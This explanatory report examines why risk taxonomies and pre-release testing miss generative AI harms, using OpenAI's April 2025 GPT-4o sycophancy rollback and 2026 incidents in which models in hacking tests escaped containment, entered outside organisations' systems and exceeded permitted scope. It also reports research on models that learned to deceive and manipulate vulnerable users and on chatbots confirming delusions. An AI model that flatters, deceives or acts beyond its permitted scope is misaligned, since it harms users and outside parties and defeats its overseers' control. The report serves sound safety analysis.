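# Risks of generative AI that appear after release and that risk taxonomies miss

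## How AI risks are listed and tested before release

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The most familiar are general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people use for everything from homework to medical questions. Before a company releases a system, its staff check it against lists of known risks, such as repeating ethnic stereotypes, giving out private data, or helping someone write malware. Some systems still cause harm after release, sometimes because nobody had thought of the danger and sometimes because nobody tested for it even though it was on a published list. Other harms arise only after many people and institutions have come to depend on the system, so tests of the model alone could not have produced them. To help explain these gaps, this section describes the terms developers use, the lists they work from, and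 the checks a model usually goes through before launch.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. A hazard is a property or condition that can cause harm if something activates it, such as the tendency of a chatbot's model to sometimes state falsehoods as confidently as facts. Harm is the damaging outcome, such as an overdose after a parent asks the chatbot how much paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. A failure mode is a specific way the hazard leads to the harm. In this example, the model quotes the adult dose, the parent does not check the packet, and the app displays no reminder to check it. Risk combines the chance of the harm with its severity. An incident is a reported event in which a system caused harm or nearly did, so a mistake that a pharmacist catches in time and reports can also count, although databases and laws define incidents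 differently.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two international standards that define "risk" differently. ISO 31000, which applies to organisations of every kind, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so good outcomes count as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues prioritise the narrower definition for advanced AI, where the main concern is people's lives and physical safety.

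The same hazard can pose different risks in different settings. A model with a given error rate on dosages carries less risk in a hospital pharmacy, where a professional checks each answer, than on the phone of a parent who has no one to check them. Testing the model can measure its error rate, but it can't show who will use the model.

### Taxonomies and registers

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of kinds of risk for a whole class of systems. Developers, regulators and researchers use it to decide what to test, report and mitigate. A risk register belongs to one organisation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a record of risks, their priority, their owners and the plans for reducing them. Ziosi and colleagues add that it should document the scope, assumptions and methods of the search for risks, as well as later changes.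 For example, a taxonomy might include "harm from poor medical information", while a register might list wrong dosages for children as a high-priority risk, assigned to the health team, with a plan to make answers refer users to the packet.

Companies often start with a taxonomy when working out which risks their own product has. Bengio and colleagues name taxonomies as one of two prominent methods for this. The other is threat modelling, in which staff map out how a particular harm could happen.

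Some risk taxonomies draw on existing policies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) used eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China and 16 policies from nine AI developers. It extracted every risk the documents named, merged entries that differed only in wording, and grouped the resulting 314 specific risks into 45 categories, those into 16 broader ones, and those into four. For example, OpenAI's rule against tailored medical advice without professional review and Google's rule against unlicensed medical practice both fall under advice in heavily regulated industries. A taxonomy made this way covers the risks that companies and governments have already chosen to restrict.

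Other risk lists start from past incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists two examples. Li and colleagues sorted 499 publicly reported generative AI incidents by the type of harm, how it occurred and who suffered it. Stanley and Lettie at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, worked from 135 incidents involving chatbots. A third approach is to read the research literature and ask experts what they expect. The best-known example comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

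### The DeepMind taxonomy and its three layers

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks in six areas. A language model, the kind of AI model that underlies a chatbot, learns from large amounts of text which words are likely to follow others.

| Risk area | Risks listed |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and social groups |
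| Information hazards | Leaking private information; correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from poor information, for example in medicine or law; leading users into unethical or illegal acts |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
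| Human-computer interaction harms | Overreliance or unsafe use when people see the system as human-like; exploiting users' trust, nudging or manipulation; stereotypes implied by an assistant's gender or ethnic identity |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental cost of operation; inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies; unequal access to the benefits |

The team finished this list in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, and warned that it probably missed risks that would become visible only over time. A revised conference version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), explains the method. The team held workshops in which DeepMind researchers tried to foresee problems, then checked for gaps by reviewing sources that ranged from computer science and gender studies to news reports.

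Both versions separate "observed" risks from "anticipated" ones. A risk could count as observed on fairly weak evidence. The 2022 paper counts harm from bad medical advice as observed, and its evidence includes a staged conversation in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot whether an invented patient should kill themselves and the chatbot said yes. The paper lists overreliance on human-like chatbots as only anticipated, warning that users might credit a chatbot with empathy or a stable identity and then trust it where that is unsafe. It also leaves out risks tied to particular applications, giving psychotherapy chatbots as an example.

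A list of this kind names what might go wrong without fixing where to look for it. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, supplied that part, with three layers of evaluation:

- **Capability** concerns the model and its components on their own. For misinformation, the question is how often the model produces false statements.
- **Human interaction** concerns people using the system. Whether a falsehood misleads anyone depends on who reads it, in what setting, and on features of the application such as clear labelling.
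- **Systemic impact** concerns society, the economy and the natural environment. Here the question is whether the system wears down trust in shared sources of information, which depends partly on whether institutions exist that check facts.

Researchers can work on all the layers at once rather than in sequence, and any of the six areas can appear at each layer. The idea of layers comes from system safety engineering, which grew out of the discovery that engineers can check every component of a complex system and still miss accidents caused by how the components and people interact. The paper also revised the six areas. One became "human autonomy and integrity harms", and the paper's example is an AI system that gains a person's trust and uses it to nudge them into unsafe behaviour.

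The DeepMind team gathered the published safety tests it knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. This is partly because a developer can run a capability test in an afternoon, whereas a system's direct effects on society may stay unknown until after release. Before then, evaluators have to rely on forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies.

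### The MIT AI Risk Repository

By 2024 there were so many taxonomies of AI risk that researchers began to combine them. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe the largest such effort, a public database that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintains. They searched academic databases in April 2024, found 17,288 documents, and after screening kept 43 that proposed a general classification of AI risks. They later added 31 more that experts recommended. The fourth version, from December 2025, holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, up from about 770 risks and 43 frameworks in the first release in August 2024. It was still the latest version that the MIT AI Risk Initiative listed in August 2026.

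The group sorts these entries in two ways. Its causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy classifies risks by type of hazard or harm, in seven domains with 24 subdomains. The group built the domain taxonomy by adapting DeepMind's 2022 scheme until it fitted the data. It keeps the older areas in recognisable form and adds a domain for failures of the AI system itself, which includes AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones and harmful interactions among several AI systems.

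The paracetamol error would go under "false or misleading information", and arguably also under "overreliance and unsafe use", since the domains overlap. In the causal classification, it would count as caused by AI, unintentional and post-deployment. Slattery and colleagues found that 62% of the risks they could code fell after deployment and 13% before it. The database counts how often people have described a risk and does not record how likely or severe it is, so these figures do not show that most harm happens after release.

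### What happens to a model before launch

Developers seldom describe their full sequence of checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an exception. It describes the company's checks as of spring 2025, and was published after OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT noticeably too eager to please.

A candidate starts as a base model trained on a large body of text. OpenAI then trains it on examples of ideal responses. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A candidate usually combines several separate adjustments, and the checks begin once it is built.

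OpenAI says it starts with offline evaluations, in which staff run the model on fixed sets of questions, without users, and score its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. It treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Internal experts then spend time talking to the model in spot checks the company calls "vibe checks". These rely on judgement and taste, and are meant to catch what automated tests miss.

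Safety evaluations matter more because a bad result can block a launch. In 2025, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users seeking the model's help to directly harm others. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It tested for deception and hallucination (confident falsehoods, such as a wrong drug dose), but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

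For its most capable models, OpenAI adds red teaming and a check for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A red team is a group of people, sometimes with automated tools, who act as adversaries and try to make the system misbehave. Unlike a fixed set of questions, a red team can follow up on whatever it finds. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no problems does not show that the risk is low, because the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make.

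The last step is an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of ordinary users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. This is the only step that involves the public. It mainly measures what people like, so a parent may well press thumbs-up on a warm, reassuring message that gives the wrong dose of medicine.

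OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as formal reasons to block a launch, and that it would sometimes add an early trial for volunteers.

### Capability thresholds

For a handful of dangers, companies publish documents called frontier AI safety frameworks, which state in advance which test results would change their plans. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises to add specified protections or withhold the model.

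Testers check whether a model could give meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies could not rule this out for new models, and they released them with additional safeguards. The companies added these safeguards because the tests had failed to show that the models were safe, without requiring proof that they were dangerous.

Older industries define their limits in terms of harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI capability threshold instead describes what a model can do, which stands in for risk without measuring it. The harm that results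 from a given level of hacking skill depends on who wants to attack whom and how good the defences are, and Ziosi and colleagues object that the frameworks often neglect such factors. They also consider thresholds a poor fit for risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

Many developers assess how much risk a new model adds relative to a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. Each release can then appear to add little risk even as the total keeps rising.

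### From a category to a decision

The 2023 DeepMind paper describes the steps between listing a risk and deciding whether to launch. Evaluators choose a risk, define it in terms of something they can observe, measure it, and judge the result against a standard of what is good enough. Three entries from the table above show how much this process can vary.

The risk that a model will help with cyberattacks goes through every step of this process. Evaluators can give the model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. The company uses its framework to interpret the count, and the result can lead to a launch, a launch with extra safeguards, or a delay.

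Developers can easily test for harmful medical misinformation by asking a model several hundred dosage questions and counting the wrong answers. It is harder to decide whether an error rate of, say, 1% is acceptable. The 2022 DeepMind paper raised this problem, asking when a model is "safe enough" and who should decide. It suggested stricter limits where the stakes are higher, and acknowledged that for some uses no adequate assurance may be possible. In practice the developer decides, and Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established mechanism for checking such decisions before release.

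A developer can list overreliance as a risk and still not test for it before release. Overreliance develops as a person uses a system repeatedly, so evaluators cannot measure it by putting a set of questions to the model. They would need to study people over weeks or months. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this work part of its launch process, so reviewers had no test result that could have justified delaying a release.

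## What it means for a risk to be unanticipated

A risk can be called unanticipated in at least five situations, which differ in who knew of the risk beforehand and what they did about it. For example, if emotional reliance on ChatGPT had caused harm after a release in the spring of 2025, people could reasonably have disagreed about whether the harm was unanticipated, because OpenAI's researchers had anticipated it but the company's launch process did not account for it.

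| Sense | Situation before release | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Unconceived | Nobody had thought of the risk | A harm with no precedent in any paper, policy or internal memo |
| Unlisted | Somebody had described the risk, but the developer's list left it out | Harm from psychotherapy chatbots, which DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy left out as specific to one application |
| Untested | The risk was on the list, but nobody tested for it or a bad result could not block the launch | Hallucination at OpenAI in early 2025, which staff measured mainly to track progress |
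| Misjudged | The developer tested for the risk but got its size or form wrong | A chatbot that handles a short question about suicide safely and a three-hour conversation badly |
| Aggregate | The harm cannot exist until many people or institutions use the system | So many job applicants send polished, near-identical letters that employers learn nothing from them |

The remedies differ too. A longer list would help with an unlisted risk but not with an untested one, where the developer lacks either a test or someone with the authority to act on the result. A misjudged risk calls for more realistic tests. A developer can forecast an aggregate risk before release but can't measure it until the system is widely used.

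Proving that nobody had thought of a risk is hard. The MIT database is so large that anyone who wants a precedent for a new harm will probably find a loose match. Any harm can look foreseen or new, depending on how broadly it is described. "Chatbots may give bad health advice" was on DeepMind's list in 2021, but few lists would include "a chatbot may congratulate someone on stopping their medication." A sensible compromise is to describe the risk just precisely enough that someone could have designed a test for it.

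### Emergent risks and their neighbours

Writers on AI often call a surprising risk "emergent". The word is more useful here in its narrower sense of a risk that a system and its surroundings produce together but neither produces alone. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a taxonomy of dangers in groups of AI systems, uses the word in much the same way when it describes "unsafe combinations of safe components".

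Suppose a chatbot has given a parent the right dose of paracetamol syrup every time for a year, and the parent has stopped reading the packet. The manufacturer then doubles the strength of the syrup and prints a warning on the box. The chatbot's answer is now out of date, and the parent misses the warning. The danger arises because the syrup changed after the parent had come to rely on the chatbot. The chatbot would have passed any test the developer ran before the change, and a parent without a chatbot would have seen the warning.

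An emergent capability, by contrast, is a skill that appears in a larger or differently trained model although nobody trained the model for it directly. The skill belongs to the model, so a developer can in principle find it before release by testing the model alone. Some uses of "emergent" also cover behaviour that depends partly on the setting. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) applies the word to behaviour such as deceiving users or exploiting flaws in a training reward, which can arise when a model with advanced reasoning works in a complex setting. Testers can often build a copy of that setting and watch what the model does.

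Distribution shift means that a model receives data unlike its training data and performs worse. The stronger syrup is a small example of this shift, which explains why the chatbot's answer became wrong, but the accident also required a parent who had stopped checking.

A rare failure is present in the model from the start. If a model gets one dosage question in 100,000 wrong, a test of 500 questions has about a 0.5% chance of including an error. A service that answers a million such questions a day will get about ten wrong. The developer is surprised because its test was small, and a large enough test of the same model would have found the fault.

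Deliberate misuse requires a person who intends harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates misuse from malfunctions and from systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment, but adds that a risk can belong to several of these categories. A new kind of fraud may surprise a developer without being emergent in the narrow sense, because the fraudster intends the harm and the model supplies the skill.

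Emergent risks and aggregate risks overlap, but the syrup accident needs only one family. An aggregate risk needs a crowd.

### Where the known/unknown matrix helps

Risk managers often sort what they know with the "Rumsfeld matrix", named after the American defence secretary who spoke in 2002 of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) gives a version for AI that separates awareness of a risk from understanding of it. In this version, a known unknown is a risk people are aware of but do not understand, and an unknown known is one they understand, at least implicitly, without being aware of it.

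The matrix is a good way to check which kinds of risk safety testing covers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses it to sort 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method. It classes 170 as tests of known knowns, such as fixed prompts that check for biased answers. Another 33 cover known unknowns, five cover unknown knowns and two cover unknown unknowns. The paper puts distribution shift among the unknown knowns because researchers who study model robustness have documented it thoroughly, but safety testers have seldom used their work.

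The matrix is misleading unless someone specifies whose knowledge it describes. Yu and colleagues place two benchmarks under unknown unknowns. For one of them, Perez and colleagues had a language model write test questions to uncover behaviour that people had not thought to look for. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites 2022 work by Perez and colleagues as early evidence of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. After 2022, sycophancy was therefore a known known for anyone who had read that work, even if a particular launch team was unaware of it.

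The matrix also records what a developer knows about a risk but not what the developer does about it. A risk that a developer understands and tests for goes in the same cell as one that it understands and ignores. This is a serious gap when trying to explain why a particular release went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

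In one of the changes, OpenAI began to use ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. The ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift larger.

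The candidate then went through the usual checks. The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers had made many versions of the update and next tried a handful of them on users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

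Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, so there was no score to set against the favourable ones. It had to decide whether a subjective impression was reason enough to hold back an update with good results, and it chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test. In either case, the people who approved the launch knew that experienced colleagues were uneasy.

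OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Staff monitored feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

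The rollback did not remove the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among those updates and report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Which sense fits the GPT-4o case

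Researchers had already conceived of sycophancy as a risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the idea of "sycophant models" to a researcher in 2021, and report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy by 2022. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found the behaviour in a range of AI assistants, which often admitted to mistakes they had not made when a user questioned them. It also found that, in the human ratings developers use for training, agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. This helps explain why training on users' approval would encourage flattery.

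Williams and colleagues came even closer to predicting the April problem. In November 2024, five months before the update, they trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement and to claim that a failed booking had gone through. In one set of experiments, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with the rest. The study could not show how often real people would reward such answers, but it tested the same kind of feedback that OpenAI later used.

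The risk was also already listed. OpenAI's public Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, contains the instruction "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out. In February 2025, members of OpenAI's model behaviour team had told a journalist that they intended to get rid of "empty praise", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*.

"Untested" describes this risk best. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no launch test for whether a new model followed it, although researchers had published sycophancy test sets that anyone could use. Only the testers' impressions suggested a problem, and OpenAI did not give them enough weight to stop the release.

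A sycophancy test might not have revealed the risk. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company should certainly have tested for sycophancy, but he also asked what the tests would have shown. Williams and colleagues ran existing sycophancy and toxicity tests on their manipulative models, which often scored little or no worse than before training. Adler also told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that training a model not to flatter might only teach it to avoid flattery that people would notice. If GPT-4o had passed a sycophancy test and then behaved as it did, OpenAI would have misjudged the risk rather than failed to test for it. In this case, though, the flattery was so crude that users spotted it almost at once, so even a simple test would probably have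 found it.

OpenAI misjudged the severity. It had expected a "fairly subtle" update and did not announce it in advance. It later said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Flattery about a cafe does little damage, but flattery in personal advice can reinforce a delusion or deepen someone's dependence on the chatbot.

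OpenAI also wrote that the training changes caused the problem "in aggregate", but this was not an aggregate risk in the sense used here, because one tester could notice the problem in one conversation.

### Harm before release in 2026

Release means making a system available to users outside the developer. In 2026 several companies found that their models had harmed outsiders during safety tests, before release.

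The tests measured how well a model could hack by asking it to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In July OpenAI disclosed that models in such a test had got out of their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident. Meta confirmed a similar case to Fortune (2026). Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, also include Google among the companies with such incidents.

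Testers had assumed that nothing the models did could reach the outside world. In Anthropic's cases, a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, led both to believe that the environment was offline when it had a working internet connection. Anthropic also told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. Meta's model also got online by mistake in a test that Irregular ran. OpenAI relied on barriers to contain the models, but the models found ways around them.

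A different assumption, that the model would respect a limit, failed in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access in one case, and the model took actions there that nobody had authorised. OpenAI describes an institute test on simulated networks in which its model went beyond the permitted scope in two instances, even though the instructions stated which systems were off limits. Better isolation would not have solved this problem, because the testers were relying on the model to stay within the limit.

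In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after a closer study found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and acted recklessly to complete their task. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both behaviors in earlier models. It concluded that the failures were of a known kind, but that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of such failures could be.

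By that account the risk was misjudged. It was also partly untested, because Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Separately, Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking the environment's internet access before the tests began, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped expose the error sooner.

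A company can fail to anticipate a risk that some of its employees have already observed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed models communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was and allowed the hacking tests to resume.

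These cases show that release is a poor dividing line for models that can act on computers. The models had no public users, yet they harmed people who had no part in the tests. When Anthropic published its first report, two of the three affected organisations had learned of the intrusion only from Anthropic, and the company was still trying to reach the third. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that other developers found their own incidents only after the first disclosure. The important moment for such a model is when it can first reach outside systems, which may be months before launch.

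### When "unforeseen" means "not prioritised"

Some critics think developers call harms unforeseen to avoid responsibility for them. Writing about technology in general, Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue in *Unintended by Design* that the phrase "unintended consequences" confuses what people did not want with what they did not expect. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug expects side effects in some patients but does not want them. According to Parvin and Pollock, technologists often use the phrase for harms they could easily have anticipated but regarded as someone else's responsibility.

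In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton gave ignorance and error as reasons why people fail to anticipate the results of their actions. He called a third reason the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider other results. The third reason fits OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update fairly well. The company had figures showing that users liked the update and came back more often, but none on the harm.

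The account of Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, also supports the critics. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". When she tested the company's technology before ChatGPT existed, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

People predict many harms that never happen, and after an accident it is easy to find the one prediction that came true. No developer can test for everything, so a developer may reasonably give a risk low priority on the evidence available at the time, provided that it later says it judged the risk to be small and does not claim that nobody predicted it.

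Internal records from before the decision are the best evidence of whether a company failed to foresee a risk or gave it low priority. If the risk was unforeseen, memos, messages and test plans should not mention it. If the company gave it low priority, they should contain signs of that, such as a warning that managers overruled or a test that staff proposed and postponed. Recorded reasons would also show whether anyone had estimated the harm before setting the risk aside. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was still working on sycophancy tests when it launched the April update, which suggests that it had given the risk low priority.

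The effort a missing test would have required also matters. A developer has a fair excuse if the test would have taken years of research, but a weak one if others had already published something usable, as they had for sycophancy. Staffing and schedules are less conclusive. According to the Georgetown brief, OpenAI had lost many safety researchers over the previous year and had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing that same month, but this doesn't show that either change delayed the sycophancy test.

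It also matters whether the company was looking for new risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety commitments of twelve developers. Nine scored zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. A company with no process for finding new risks may truthfully say that it did not foresee one, but it is still responsible for deciding not to look.

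The public evidence is enough to reject the claim that GPT-4o's sycophancy was unforeseen, but it does not show whether the people who approved the launch understood how much harm flattery could do. The Georgetown brief asks what OpenAI's internal research and messages showed about the risk before 25 April, who authorised the release, and how the update scored on the company's own safety measures.

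## Harms that develop through repeated personal use

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made its replies so crudely flattering that users complained right away. A milder tendency to agree with users is harder to notice because no single reply looks wrong. It can still do harm over weeks of use, since a chatbot's replies one day affect what a person believes and asks the next.

In an invented example, a woman uses a chatbot to tidy up her work emails. In the second week she mentions that a colleague left her off a meeting invitation, and the chatbot replies that her frustration makes sense. In the fourth week she writes that the colleague is shutting her out, and the chatbot helps her draft a firm message. In the sixth week she asks whether a fault in her calendar might also be part of a campaign against her, and the chatbot suggests ways in which it could be. The early replies are what most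 people would want from an assistant, and even the last one answers the question she asked. But by then she believes there is a campaign against her, when at first she had only mentioned a missing invitation.

### How the loop builds

Users first get practical help from a chatbot, which gives them a reason to trust it with something more personal. Many ChatGPT users had begun confiding in it by the spring of 2025, as OpenAI realised after its April update.

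A user who asks a personal question can seldom look up the answer, so she is likely to judge the reply by how it feels. If she gives agreeable replies a thumbs-up, her ratings can feed into training, as users' ratings did before the April update. Agreeable replies also affect her directly. She goes back to the chatbot that seemed to understand her and questions it a little less each time.

Suppose a user describes an event to a chatbot in the second week, and in the fourth week describes someone's motive as if it were a fact. A language model bases its reply on the text it receives, including earlier messages in the conversation and, if the product has a memory feature, material from previous conversations. A model that tends to accept the user's account will therefore give a more one-sided reply in the fourth week than in the second, even though nobody has altered the model. OpenAI saw some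 cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

Suppose she starts out 20% sure that the colleague is plotting against her (odds of 1 to 4), and each supportive conversation multiplies those odds by 1.1. One conversation raises her confidence to about 22%, a change she would hardly notice, but 30 conversations raise it to 81%.

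The multiplier is made up, and real people do not update their beliefs so neatly, but the calculation suggests why most users never end up in this position. If a sceptical friend divides the user's odds by 1.1 as often as the chatbot multiplies them by 1.1, the user stays at 20%. Users with few friends lack this correction, and those who come to prefer the chatbot's company gradually lose it.

### Why tests of single answers miss it

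A single-prompt test sends the model one message and grades the reply. Most of the replies in the example would pass. A strict grader could fail the second-week reply for not asking about the colleague's side, but the same rule would also fail many kind and harmless replies to other people.

Longer test conversations do not necessarily help. In one common design, testers fix the whole dialogue in advance and the model supplies only the last reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes such tests, typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. These tests can show whether a new model recovers from another model's mistakes, but not whether its own replies would have led the user to the same point, because the user's lines do not respond to anything it writes.

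Repeated use can harm people in ways that grading a model's text cannot detect. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that fixed pre-release scoring rules cannot detect harms such as emotional dependency, even in principle. They are right about the dependency itself, but developers can still test for model behaviour that contributes to it, such as accepting an unsupported accusation.

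*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on chatbots and mental health, recommends assessing how a conversation develops instead of where it ends. It describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, usually without a single tipping point. It also lists harms that can occur even when nothing in the text is overtly unsafe, including compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people.

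### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, provides the best evidence on how often real conversations look like this. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using a tool that kept them from reading individual chats. A small model first screened out conversations of negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

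The study treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic, or their actions do not fit their values. Deferring to an expert does not count, and losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to avoid one of these problems. Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

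| Type of potential | Definition | What counts as severe | Severe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs | The AI confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value-judgement distortion | The user delegates moral judgements to the AI | The user systematically outsources moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
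| Action distortion | The user delegates decisions or actions that depend on values | The user outsources many decisions and actions across different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Because software development made up about 40% of use, an overall average understates the rate among people who use the chatbot for personal matters.

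The rates of severe cases are rough estimates. In a check against human raters, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale, but this counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a match. Moderate reality distortion potential was about five times as common as severe. If the model had wrongly rated one in 20 moderate conversations as severe, these would make up about a quarter of the severe group. If it had rated severe conversations as moderate, the true severe rate would be higher than the reported one.

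Even a low rate can involve many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they found for Claude, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Rates at other companies may differ because their models and users differ.

The study also found some direct evidence of the loop. It grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential into 132 clusters of similar behaviour, and in most clusters the distortion grew during the conversation. It usually came from Claude agreeing with something the user already believed, and rarely from outright invention. In one cluster, users suspected that people were watching or persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidental timing as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED", and the users' theories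 became more elaborate.

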